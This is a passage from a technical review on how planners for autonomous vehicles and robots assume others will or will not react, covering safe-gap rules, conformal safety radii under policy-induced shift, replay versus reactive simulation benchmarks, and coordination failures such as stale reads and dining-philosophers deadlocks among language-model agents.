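where v is its own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The rear car may take a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. After that it must brake at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

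Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 40 m. It would have to be 65 m if the designer assumed that the front car could stop dead, and close to zero if the designer assumed that the front car would keep its speed.

The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is 5 m too short, and the rear car could hit the front car at about 6 m/s. Larger safety factors reduce this risk, but they also make the rear car leave larger gaps, which other drivers will fill.

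Similar rules cover sideways movement and right of way. A car with priority must still brake if it can see that another car will not yield. The proof shows that if all cars keep these distances and respond properly when a gap becomes dangerous, they do not collide. If another car breaks the rules, there may be a collision, but the ego car will not have caused it. The guarantee covers only responsibility for a collision, and a passenger may reasonably want one that covers injury as well.

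### Counting on others to yield

A car that merges only into an existing 40 m gap may wait a long time. Human drivers often start to move over and expect somebody to make room. Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan, in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), gave a simulated car the ability to plan around such reactions. They estimated what a driver cares about, such as making progress and keeping clear of others, from recorded driving. For each plan the car might follow, they calculated the driver's best response, which is the best choice for the driver if that plan stays fixed. The car then chose the plan that worked out best given that response.

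This produced efficient driving that nobody had explicitly programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver, expecting the driver to slow down, whereas a planner that treated the driver as passive would have stayed behind. At a crossing, it edged backwards to encourage the other driver to go first.

The driver may not respond as predicted. Suppose the car merges at 20 m/s, 10 m ahead of a driver doing 25 m/s. If the driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after one second, the gap shrinks to about 0.8 m. If the driver is looking at a phone and starts braking half a second later, they collide at a relative speed of about 3 m/s. The same plan that saves time can therefore lead to a collision, and the car commits to it before it can observe whether the driver brakes in time.

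One safeguard is to merge only while the car can still avoid a collision without the other driver's help. In this example, if the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it has to start doing so within 1.17 seconds of merging. An attentive driver would have begun to brake only 0.17 seconds before that, so the car would have to recognise almost instantly that the driver was not braking. A cautious planner would therefore look for a larger gap.

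Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018) rely on pedestrians in a similar way in *PORCA*. They wanted a robot scooter to drive through a campus crowd of nearly one person per square metre. Their model predicts how pedestrians will move using ORCA with two changes. Simulated pedestrians who get stuck head-on become increasingly impatient to find a way round. Those very close to the scooter also take more than half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, because the scooter cannot step sideways.

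Many people do behave this way near a vehicle, and Luo and colleagues report that the scooter drove safely and smoothly. The planner also allows for uncertainty about where each pedestrian is going. But the prediction that people near the scooter will take most of the responsibility is least reliable for someone who has not noticed the scooter.

### Vehicles known to give way

If a car always stops for pedestrians, they have less reason to wait for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually hold back because a human driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. A car that reliably stops largely removes that risk, and Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians could then cross with impunity. The car would remain safe but might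 move very slowly through a busy city centre.

This prediction comes from a model, and the direct evidence is more anecdotal. In the cafeteria, one customer walked up to inspect the robot as it started. The robot stopped and turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and the customer moved round with it, staying in front of it. Trautman and colleagues call this the "robot dance". *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes more persistent obstruction by children in a Japanese shopping mall, who repeatedly blocked a robot's way. In response, the researchers had the robot predict when this was likely and move towards adults.

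These cases show that people can hold up a robot that always gives way, and that some do it for fun. They do not show how often pedestrians or drivers would do it to save time, or whether they would do it more as they learned how the vehicles behave. Not everyone who walks in front of a stationary robot is exploiting it. Trautman and colleagues observed that when a robot stops completely, people cannot tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them. Their robot kept turning while it looked for a way through, which made it easier to see that it was still trying to pass.

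## Statistical guarantees and tests built on recorded behaviour

Engineers use records of how pedestrians behaved around human drivers to decide how much room a car should leave and to test its software in simulated traffic. Both uses normally assume that the recorded people would have behaved the same way around a different car, which is a form of the assumption that other agents will not react. If pedestrians step out more boldly in front of cars that always stop, the records go out of date once those cars arrive.

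### From recorded errors to a safety radius

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to calculate a margin that has a stated probability of being wide enough. It does not require a theory of how people walk. It works even with a poor predictor, whose larger errors produce a wider margin.

Suppose engineers film 99 encounters between a car and a pedestrian. For each encounter, a program predicts the pedestrian's path, and the engineers record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and use the 90th, which is 0.8 m, as the safety radius. In the next encounter, the car stays more than 0.8 m from the predicted path.

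The pedestrian will stay within that radius with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, add the next encounter's error to the 99 recorded ones. If the next encounter is no different in kind, its error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the largest or anything in between. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 0.8 m. In general, with n recordings and a permitted failure rate of α, the radius is the kth smallest error, where

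k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With fewer than nine recordings, k is larger than n for a 90% guarantee, so no finite radius is enough.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If the new encounter were shuffled in with the 99 recordings, nobody could pick it out by how the pedestrian behaved. Independent encounters with the same kind of car on the same kind of street are exchangeable, but adding an encounter with a car that drives differently breaks exchangeability if pedestrians respond to the difference.

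Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for this by setting the radius to a slightly larger recorded error. With 1,000 recordings, they use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. They can then be at least 95% sure that the coverage, the share of encounters in which the pedestrian stays inside the region, is at least 90%.

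### Why the radius goes out of date

The 0.8 m radius changes how the car drives, so pedestrians behave differently around it and the recorded errors may no longer apply. This is a policy-induced shift, in which a change to the ego agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) changes how other agents behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls it an "endogenous distribution shift" and builds on performative prediction, a framework for studying how predictive models influence the outcomes they predict (Perdomo et al., 2020). A navigation app has the same problem if it tells thousands of drivers that a side road is empty and they then fill it.

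If the engineers record new encounters and recalculate, people's behaviour changes again. Whether the radius ever settles depends on how strongly they respond.

Suppose that pedestrians swerve when a car passes close to them. A car with a small safety radius passes close, so people swerve and the errors are large. A car with a large radius keeps its distance, so people walk straight on and the errors are small. If the car has been using a radius of r metres, let the radius needed for 90% coverage be

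1.8 − 0.8r

A radius of 1 m is a fixed point, meaning that the behaviour it produces requires that same radius (1.8 − 0.8 = 1). The engineers do not know the formula, so they start with a cautious 2 m, record how people behave, and then use the measured radius for the next round.

| Round | Radius used (m) | Radius needed (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | Far too cautious |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.64 | Coverage below 90% |
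| 3 | 1.64 | 0.49 | Too cautious |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.41 | Coverage below 90% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.67 | Too cautious |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.26 | Coverage below 90% |

The radius settles slowly. Its distance from 1 m shrinks by a fifth with each recalibration, so the engineers need 11 recalibrations to get within 10 cm. In every second round the car gives less protection than promised, even though the engineers used fresh data and calculated correctly, because each new radius fits the previous situation.

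If people respond more strongly, so that the radius needed is 2.2 − 1.2r, the fixed point is still 1 m, but recalibration moves the radius away from it. Even if the engineers start at 1.1 m, they get 0.88, then 1.14, 0.83 and 1.21 m. At the thirteenth recalibration the formula gives a negative radius. If they use zero instead, the radius then alternates between zero and 2.2 m.

Whether the radius settles depends on the feedback gain, which is how much an agent's next choice changes, after the others have responded, per unit of change in its last choice. The gain is 0.8 and 1.2 in these examples. If it is below 1, each error is smaller than the last and the radius settles, but the errors grow if it is above 1.

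Recalibration swings between too much caution and too little when caution makes other people more predictable. If wide detours confused people instead, a larger radius would make the errors larger, and the radius needed might be 0.2 + 0.8r. Starting from 2 m, the engineers would then get 1.8, 1.64 and 1.51 m, and the car would always have more room than it needed.

### Adding a margin for the change of plan

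Some earlier methods widen the radius after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over a long run, this can bring the average number of misses to the right level, but the misses may all come just after the car's behaviour changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues sought a guarantee for every round. Their method, first released in November 2025 and later revised, measures the radius needed under the current plan and adds the most it could grow when the plan changes.

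Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the latest recordings call for, and κ an upper limit on the feedback gain. The next radius, r′, has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

The new radius appears on both sides because a bigger change needs a bigger margin. When the recordings call for a smaller radius than the current one, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In the example with a gain of 0.8, q is 0.2 m after the first round. The rule gives (0.2 + 0.8 × 2) / 1.8 = 1 m, which is the fixed point. The car reaches it in one step only because the people in the example respond exactly as strongly as the limit allows. If the engineers had overestimated the gain at 0.9, they would have chosen 1.05 m and then 1.003 m, both slightly more cautious than necessary. If they had underestimated it at 0.5, they would have chosen 0.8 m when the car needed 1.16 m, and coverage would have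 fallen below 90%.

The proof now depends on the limit on how strongly people respond. This limit is the product of two sensitivities, how much the car's plan changes when the radius changes and how much other people's paths change when the plan changes. The proof assumes both are limited, so that a small change in driving leads to a proportionally small change in where people walk. This is doubtful when people choose between distinct options. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross before or after the car may change their mind because of a tiny difference in its speed, and end up several metres from where they would otherwise have been.

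Even where the limit exists, it is hard to calculate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula whose value grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they say it can be far too cautious even for plans of moderate length. They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead, but the estimate may then be too low.

Their update rule requires a gain below 1. Otherwise, each metre added to the radius could change people's behaviour enough to require another metre. Their proof that the radius settles requires a gain below 1/3, because each round can multiply the distance from the fixed point by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ), where κ is the gain, and this factor is less than 1 only when κ is below 1/3. The radius can still settle at higher gains, as it did at once in the example with a gain of 0.8.

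The engineers also need a first radius that they already know to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that a sufficiently large one will usually do, but in a crowd a large radius may leave the car with nowhere to go, as in the freezing robot problem. Each round has its own guarantee, but a guarantee that covers several rounds together has to allow for the sum of their chances of an unlucky set of recordings. At 5% per round, that sum reaches 100% at 20 rounds, so there is no longer any guarantee for all the rounds together.

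### A collapse, and a test without one

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks in a straight line but moves away as the car approaches, and they deliberately used a predictor that ignores this reaction. They recorded 1,000 encounters per round and aimed for 90% coverage.

With the added margin, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed on target. With naive recalibration, which uses each newly measured radius without a margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius had settled. Two methods that calibrated only once kept a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

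Coverage near zero means that the pedestrian left the predicted region in almost every run, but the car did not necessarily hit the pedestrian in those runs. The drop was so steep partly because the simulated pedestrians all react alike. Random variation shifts each one by only about 0.11 in each direction over a whole encounter, so a radius 0.24 too small misses almost everybody. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage among them would probably fall less sharply. The simulation does show that the failure can be almost total. It can also be hard to notice, because the methods that calibrated once also gave the car routes that scored better.

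The result was different in the second test, where one drone flew among five others and used a safety filter to stay outside the predicted regions around them. The radius of these regions shrank from 8 m to about 1 m with the added margin, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But there were no collisions under any method, and naive recalibration did not collapse.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to how the other five drones were trained. They had trained together with the same policy and the same penalty for collisions, so their policy was already adapted to neighbours that would avoid them. They hardly changed their behaviour when the ego drone flew more aggressively or more cautiously, which left almost no policy-induced shift for the margin to protect against. The test therefore shows that the method can work with six drones, but not that it prevents the failure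 it was designed for.

It also shows that overestimating how strongly the drones respond can keep the radius larger than it needs to be. The researchers assumed a gain of 0.6, much higher than the drones' real response, so the radius was still 3.82 m after the first round, although about 1.31 m would have been enough based on the recordings. The radius did eventually settle, but the proof that it settles does not cover a gain as high as 0.6.

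### Two vehicles, then three

Binny and Dixit's method, also from November 2025, has no margin for the change of plan. They repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing, each time moving it only part of the way to the newly measured value. They prove that the process converges if the feedback gain is below 1. The safety guarantee applies at the fixed point, so it does not cover earlier rounds.

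In the simulations, vehicles start around a circle and have to cross to roughly opposite points. Each vehicle repeatedly predicts the others' movements and plans a short distance ahead. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle keeps clear of a conformal region, which is allowed to miss 15% of positions. With three, every vehicle keeps clear of such regions, and the allowed miss rate is 10%. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide.

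| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Positions missed, two vehicles | Successful runs, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Positions missed, three vehicles | Successful runs, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety region | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
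| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained each time | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the ego vehicle much too cautious. Its regions missed only 0.3% of positions, although they were allowed to miss 15%. It never collided, but in 19 of 200 runs it did not reach its goal in time, which Binny and Dixit attribute to deadlocks. The calibration data came from a vehicle that left no margin and often crashed. Presumably the other vehicle's path was harder to predict in those encounters than when the ego vehicle kept its distance.

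With three vehicles, the same procedure failed in the opposite direction, with 40.4% of positions falling outside the regions, four times the permitted rate. All three vehicles had become more cautious at once, and their average detours grew three- to fourfold, so the old recordings may have represented the new paths poorly. Making every region larger, or every region smaller, could not have corrected both results.

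The regions missed 40.4% of positions, but only 2.3% of cases ended in a collision. A miss does not always cause a collision, because a vehicle can leave its region on the side away from the ego vehicle or when nobody is near, and the ego vehicle keeps adjusting its plan. The low collision rate is reassuring, but the statistical guarantee does not explain it, because it no longer held.

The repeated calibration with two vehicles followed much the same pattern as the numerical example with a gain of 0.8. In the first round, the regions missed 0.2% of positions and the vehicle took a wide detour. In the second, they missed 16.6%, slightly more than permitted, and collisions rose from zero to 6.5%. In the third and fourth, they missed about 12%, and collisions fell to 2.5% and then 0.5%.

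With three vehicles, the process seemed to settle after four rounds, but the regions started to change again when Binny and Dixit continued it, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The second round had the best results, with 9.8% of positions missed and 89.5% of runs successful. The success rate fell to 81% in the third round.

A small change from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence that a system has settled. In the example with a gain of 1.2, engineers who started at 1.01 m would measure 0.988 m in the next round. This 2 cm change is the start of a growing oscillation, but it is small enough to be mistaken for convergence.

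Stronger damping can help. If the engineers in that example moved only halfway to each new value, they would go from 1.1 m to 0.99 m and then to 1.001 m. Binny and Dixit mostly moved 80% or 90% of the way. At 90%, the swings in the example would shrink by only 2% per round. In their simulations, the oscillation was stronger with less damping, as the example would predict.

Retraining the predictor in every round gave the best results with three vehicles, but the regions missed 71% of positions in the first round and 27% in the second. An operator could not reasonably run those rounds among real people.

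### Shifts with other causes

Behaviour around a vehicle also changes for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. For example, people walk differently in fog or in a dense crowd. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues published a method for such cases in *When Environments Shift* (February 2026). The method requires a measurable sign of the current conditions, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on recordings from several conditions, use it to produce artificial prediction errors for the vehicle's current conditions, and calculate the safety radius from those errors. They then widen the radius to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors.

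The test used a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The obstacles' destinations shifted further to the side in each of ten settings. When the vehicle fixed its whole plan at the start, a radius calibrated in one setting led to frequent safety violations in the others. The widened radius kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten settings, with almost no violations. When the vehicle could revise its plan while moving, even the unwidened radius led to fewer collisions, although the obstacles still left their regions more often than the target allowed.

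Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts that are a response to the ego vehicle to future work. These are harder to handle because the vehicle's plan can make their measurable sign of a shift out of date before the vehicle uses it. In the test, the sign is the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short period before planning begins, and people who move aside for the vehicle change that speed in response to its plan. The thickness of fog, by contrast, does not depend on the plan.

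### Testing among cars that cannot respond

Early rounds of calibration can be unsafe, so engineers have good reason to run them in simulation, where they already test new driving software. The result then depends on how the simulated road users behave.

The simplest approach is log replay. Engineers record real traffic, put the software under test in control of the recording car, and make everyone else repeat exactly what they did. The recorded movements are realistic, but the other road users can't respond to what the software does. If it drives at 10 m/s where the recorded driver drove at 15 m/s, a replayed car following 20 m behind at 15 m/s will hit it four seconds later.

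In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They rebuilt recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and tested four driving programs in them. They ran each test twice, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that followed their recorded routes but braked when something was in the way. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Of the 195, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car.

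Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that replay under-counts such collisions, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. Their rule for assigning fault also favours the tested car. It never blames that car when a faster vehicle hits it from behind, even if the tested car slowed down for no reason.

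Replay can also make a test too easy. Suppose a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge. The replayed driver leaves the same gap for the tested car, however abruptly it cuts in. An engineer who saw only the results would not know whether the merge succeeded because the software chose the gap well or because the recorded driver had slowed down for the original car.

Average scores can hide both kinds of error. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the widely used nuPlan benchmark, a simple car-following program scored 0.73 with replayed traffic and 0.76 with reactive traffic. A small gap is to be expected, because nuPlan mainly penalises collisions that are the tested car's fault, and most false collisions in replay are not its fault. Similarly, the four programs in the AETHER tests ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although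 the scores of adjacent programs were too close to tell apart.

### Scripted and learned partners

Simulated traffic that reacts by a simple rule also has weaknesses. Most benchmarks use the Intelligent Driver Model, in which each car keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these cars do not react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, even one that is trying to merge, and then brake too hard when it does. Driving software can exploit this passivity.

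Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the rule-based cars with SMART, a model that learned to drive from recordings of real traffic, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all overall scores fell, so the rule-based traffic had made the planners look better than they were. But many planners did better in lane changes and turns, where other drivers now made room for them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes a similar replacement and reports that the learned cars behave more realistically and with more variety than the rule-based ones.

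A planner can also overfit to the other drivers it trains with. In self-play, a program controls every car in a scene, so it trains only with copies of itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested such a program and four others in different kinds of traffic, using 1,000 crowded scenes. A run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how smoothly and accurately the car drives. The table leaves out the weaker of the two rule-based planners.

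| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Traffic learned from recordings | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59 | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Rule-based | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| Learned from recordings | 34 | 28 | 37 | 38 |
| Self-play combined with rules | 74 | 57 | 63 | 52 |

The self-play program scored 59 among cars trained the same way and 12 to 22 points less in other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had adapted too closely to its training partners. Part of the drop has another cause, since the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also lost 5 points when moved from self-play traffic to rule-based traffic. But the rule-based planner lost nothing in traffic learned from recordings, where the self-play program lost 12 points, so the conclusion seems mostly right.

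Replay favoured the planner that had learned to imitate recorded drivers. That planner was about level with the self-play program under replay, but 17 points behind it in rule-based traffic. A car that drives much as the original driver did stays close to where the original car was when the surrounding traffic was recorded, so the replayed movements still fit around it. Replay therefore partly measures resemblance to the recorded driver.

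When Distelzweig and colleagues adjusted the self-play cars to drive cautiously, the rule-based planner did worse than it had among aggressive cars, scoring 8 compared with 21. This may be because cautious cars hesitate and block the road, and a planner that waits behind them never reaches its goal.

The kind of traffic also matters in training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that training with reactive instead of replayed traffic reduced collisions in the first second of a simulated drive by more than 23%. The advantage shrank when the car revised its plan most often, every half second. An even mix of reactive and replayed traffic gave the most reliable results, perhaps because simulated drivers drift into odd behaviour over time and recorded ones do not.

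Comparing a planner with a recorded human driver can be unfair even when the surrounding traffic reacts. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) makes this comparison in reactive traffic. The planner did slightly better at keeping its distance, by 2.6 percentage points for the gap to the car in front and 1.9 for clearance. The paper acknowledges that the planner may have done better because the replayed human could not respond to the simulated cars.

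### Where the reactions come from

A reactive simulator's reactions usually come from another set of recordings, which show how people respond to human drivers. If people treat a driverless car differently, a simulator trained on these recordings will be wrong in the same way as a safety radius calibrated on them. Li and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

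In some simulators, only some of the agents react. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, the cars respond to the car being tested, but pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements. A planner could therefore score well without being tested on pedestrians who hesitate, speed up or turn back because of it.

*ReactSim-Bench* tests the simulated road users themselves. In its 2,636 scenarios, the automated car departs from the recording by changing its speed, direction or position in the lane. The benchmark measures whether the other road users respond without colliding, leaving the road or moving in impossible ways. These checks are useful, but a response can pass all of them and still differ from what a person would do.

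In AETHER, Li and colleagues model the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road at each moment, based on the gap to the nearest car, how long the pedestrian has waited, and whether the car is yielding. They estimated most of these effects from recorded crossings. This is a clear advance on scripted pedestrians, who in their tests stepped out even when the car was on a parallel road. But the recordings contained few yielding cars, so the researchers had to assume the effect of yielding. Their simulated pedestrians set off earlier in 92% of cases when the car yielded, and that figure partly reflects the assumption.

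## Language-model agents that plan and act in a shared workspace

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies run several of these agents at once on the same code, documents or servers. Each agent reads part of the shared workspace, reasons about what it has read, and acts as if nothing has changed since. This is a stricter form of the passive assumption than the one used in velocity obstacles, which at least allows for the other robot to keep moving.

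### Stale reads

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures of agent teams are failures of concurrency control, the branch of computer science that deals with programs using the same data at the same time. Their main example has two coding agents. Agent A reads utils.py, a file of helper functions, and begins to write main.py, which will call the helper f_A. While A is still reasoning, agent B tidies utils.py and renames f_A to func_A. A then saves main.py, which calls a function that no longer exists.

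Both agents did their own tasks correctly, but the program broke because A relied on a stale read, which is information that was true when an agent read it but false by the time the agent used it. In a related failure, the lost update, two agents read the same file, improve different functions, and each save the whole file. The second save overwrites the first agent's work, and neither agent notices.

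Language models make stale reads more likely because they may reason for minutes between reading a file and saving changes to it. Suppose other agents change the relevant data once every ten minutes on average, at random times. A database operation lasting ten milliseconds would run into such a change about once in 60,000 attempts, while an agent that reasons for five minutes would have a 39% chance of acting on out-of-date information.

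A missing function causes an error when the program runs, but *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stale read that raised no alarm. A faulty update had left three services on a server cluster running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, called a canary, using whatever version the service was running. The canary would later receive a small share of real traffic.

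A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the service's version after 4.5 seconds and used it to create the canary at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still running the bad version.

If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. So the agents produced a result they could not have reached by working one after the other, in either order. Database engineers call a system serialisable if it rules out such results.

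Giving each agent its own files would not have prevented the conflict. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same thing. They conflicted because each agent's writes affected what the other read.

Lyu and colleagues say that a stronger model would have acted no differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is slightly overstated, since A's final check listed the new canary and A dismissed it as outside its task. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's version. But even a perfect final check is out of date as soon as another agent changes something.

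### Locks, checks and a fixed order

Databases have two standard remedies. With locks, a program reserves the data it reads or writes, and other programs wait until it has finished. With optimistic control, programs work without waiting for each other. Before a program commits (makes its changes final), the system checks that nothing it read has changed. If something has, the program starts again.

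Locking and optimistic control both protect agents from stale reads, but they can use up all the time that working in parallel was meant to save. Agents read widely before they act, so they lock many resources, and they hold the locks while they reason. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with locks, B had locked the service that A wanted to repair, and A had locked the list that B wanted to add the canary to. The system had to cancel B's work to end the deadlock. With optimistic control, B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, although only one of the canary's settings was wrong.

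The CoAgent system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs only the affected part of its work. Notification alone can make agents react to each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent has to set x to half of y while the other has to set y to half of x. If the first agent finishes before the second starts, they end with x = 4 and y = 2. If they work at the same time, both write 4. Each is then notified that the number it used has changed and writes 2, which triggers another notification, so each writes 1, and so on.

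CoAgent prevents this by putting the agents in a fixed order before they start. Each agent is notified only of changes made by agents ahead of it. The first agent sets x to 4 and finishes. The second is notified of the change, corrects y to 2 and stops. Any order works if all the agents share it. Since changes to a live server take effect at once, each tool also needs a way to undo its changes. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, have to wait until all the agents ahead have finished.

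The researchers compared these methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs of each.

| Method | Average speed (taking turns = 1) | Time in the canary case | Canary's final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 s | Good |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Good |
| Checking before commit | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Good |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Good |

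Without coordination, 13% of all runs ended correctly. Ordinary work would fail less often, because the researchers designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it did not matter. The proof that CoAgent is serialisable assumes that agents judge notifications correctly and that every tool declares what it reads and changes.

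Yang and colleagues conclude that neither standard remedy is best everywhere, since locks are inefficient when agents reason for a long time and retries are inefficient when agents often conflict. They cite a coding system called CAID, which succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when each agent worked on a separate copy of the code and a check ran before the copies were combined. It succeeded on 55.5% when the agents shared one copy, slightly below the 57.2% for a single agent.

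The share of team failures caused by concurrency is less clear. In an earlier audit, 36.9% of failures fell into a category called "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent data. But agents can also misunderstand each other when their information is up to date, so the share caused by concurrency is probably lower.

### The dining philosophers

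Agents with current information can also get in each other's way if they all act on it at the same moment. The standard example is a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Taking the left fork and then the right would work for one philosopher if the other four never reached for a fork. But if all five pick up their left forks at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other.

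Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put copies of a language model in the philosophers' seats. At each step, a copy could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. It could see whether the forks beside it were free. The instructions asked the copies to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group and share them fairly. In the main test all five chose at the same moment, and in another they took turns and could see the effect of earlier moves. The revised version of the paper gives these results:

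| Model | Runs of each test | Deadlock when choosing at once (95% interval) | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11–47%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34–74%) | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48–86%) | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74–97%) | 0% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0% |

A program that chose at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Randomness helps because the philosophers block each other completely only if they all hold the fork on the same side. If five agents each toss a coin to pick a side, all five pick the same one only one time in 16. Copies of a model that reason alike pick the same side much more often. In one run from the first version of the study, three copies of GPT-5.2 each explained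 that a consistent order would help and took the fork on their right. But such an order helps only if it has some philosophers take the left fork first.

GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok did have one advantage over the random program, averaging about 0.45 meals per step for the whole table, compared with 0.30.

Claude and Grok also failed when they took turns, for a different reason. In its failed runs, Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful runs. No copy held two forks, and none put its fork down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a long enough lack of progress as deadlock, so a run could fail through excessive waiting alone.

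### What brought the 90% down

The researchers then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often. They tested each change in 20 runs, except the single round of messages, which had 30.

| Change | Deadlock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 70–95% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0–16% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 1–24% |
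| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% | 64–95% |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0–16% |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 0–16% |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 1–24% |

One round of messages hardly helped because each copy sent its message together with its move, so its neighbours read about the plan too late. With three rounds, the copies discussed their plans before any of them moved and could change them in response to each other. This took four to five times as many calls to the model, but the group ate about four times as many meals.

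Under the ordering rule, which needed no messages, even-numbered philosophers were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and whoever misses it waits empty-handed, so the five can never all hold one fork each. The rate of meals was the same in all 20 runs, which suggests that the copies followed the rule exactly. But the meals were shared less evenly than with any of the other successful changes.

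Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the advice to predict neighbours as an instruction to reason, with no rule for coordinating. But the advice also included a suggestion that the copies consider waiting if everyone was likely to take a fork at once, which may account for some of the drop to 5%.

Twenty runs without a deadlock are consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%, so the results cannot show which of the successful changes is best. The fall from 90% is much too large to be chance, but the researchers tested these changes on only one model.

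Adding philosophers also reduced deadlock. With ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% and Llama's to 16.7%. Ten identical copies would deadlock as surely as five, so the copies must have varied somewhat, and each extra philosopher added another chance that one of them would break the pattern.

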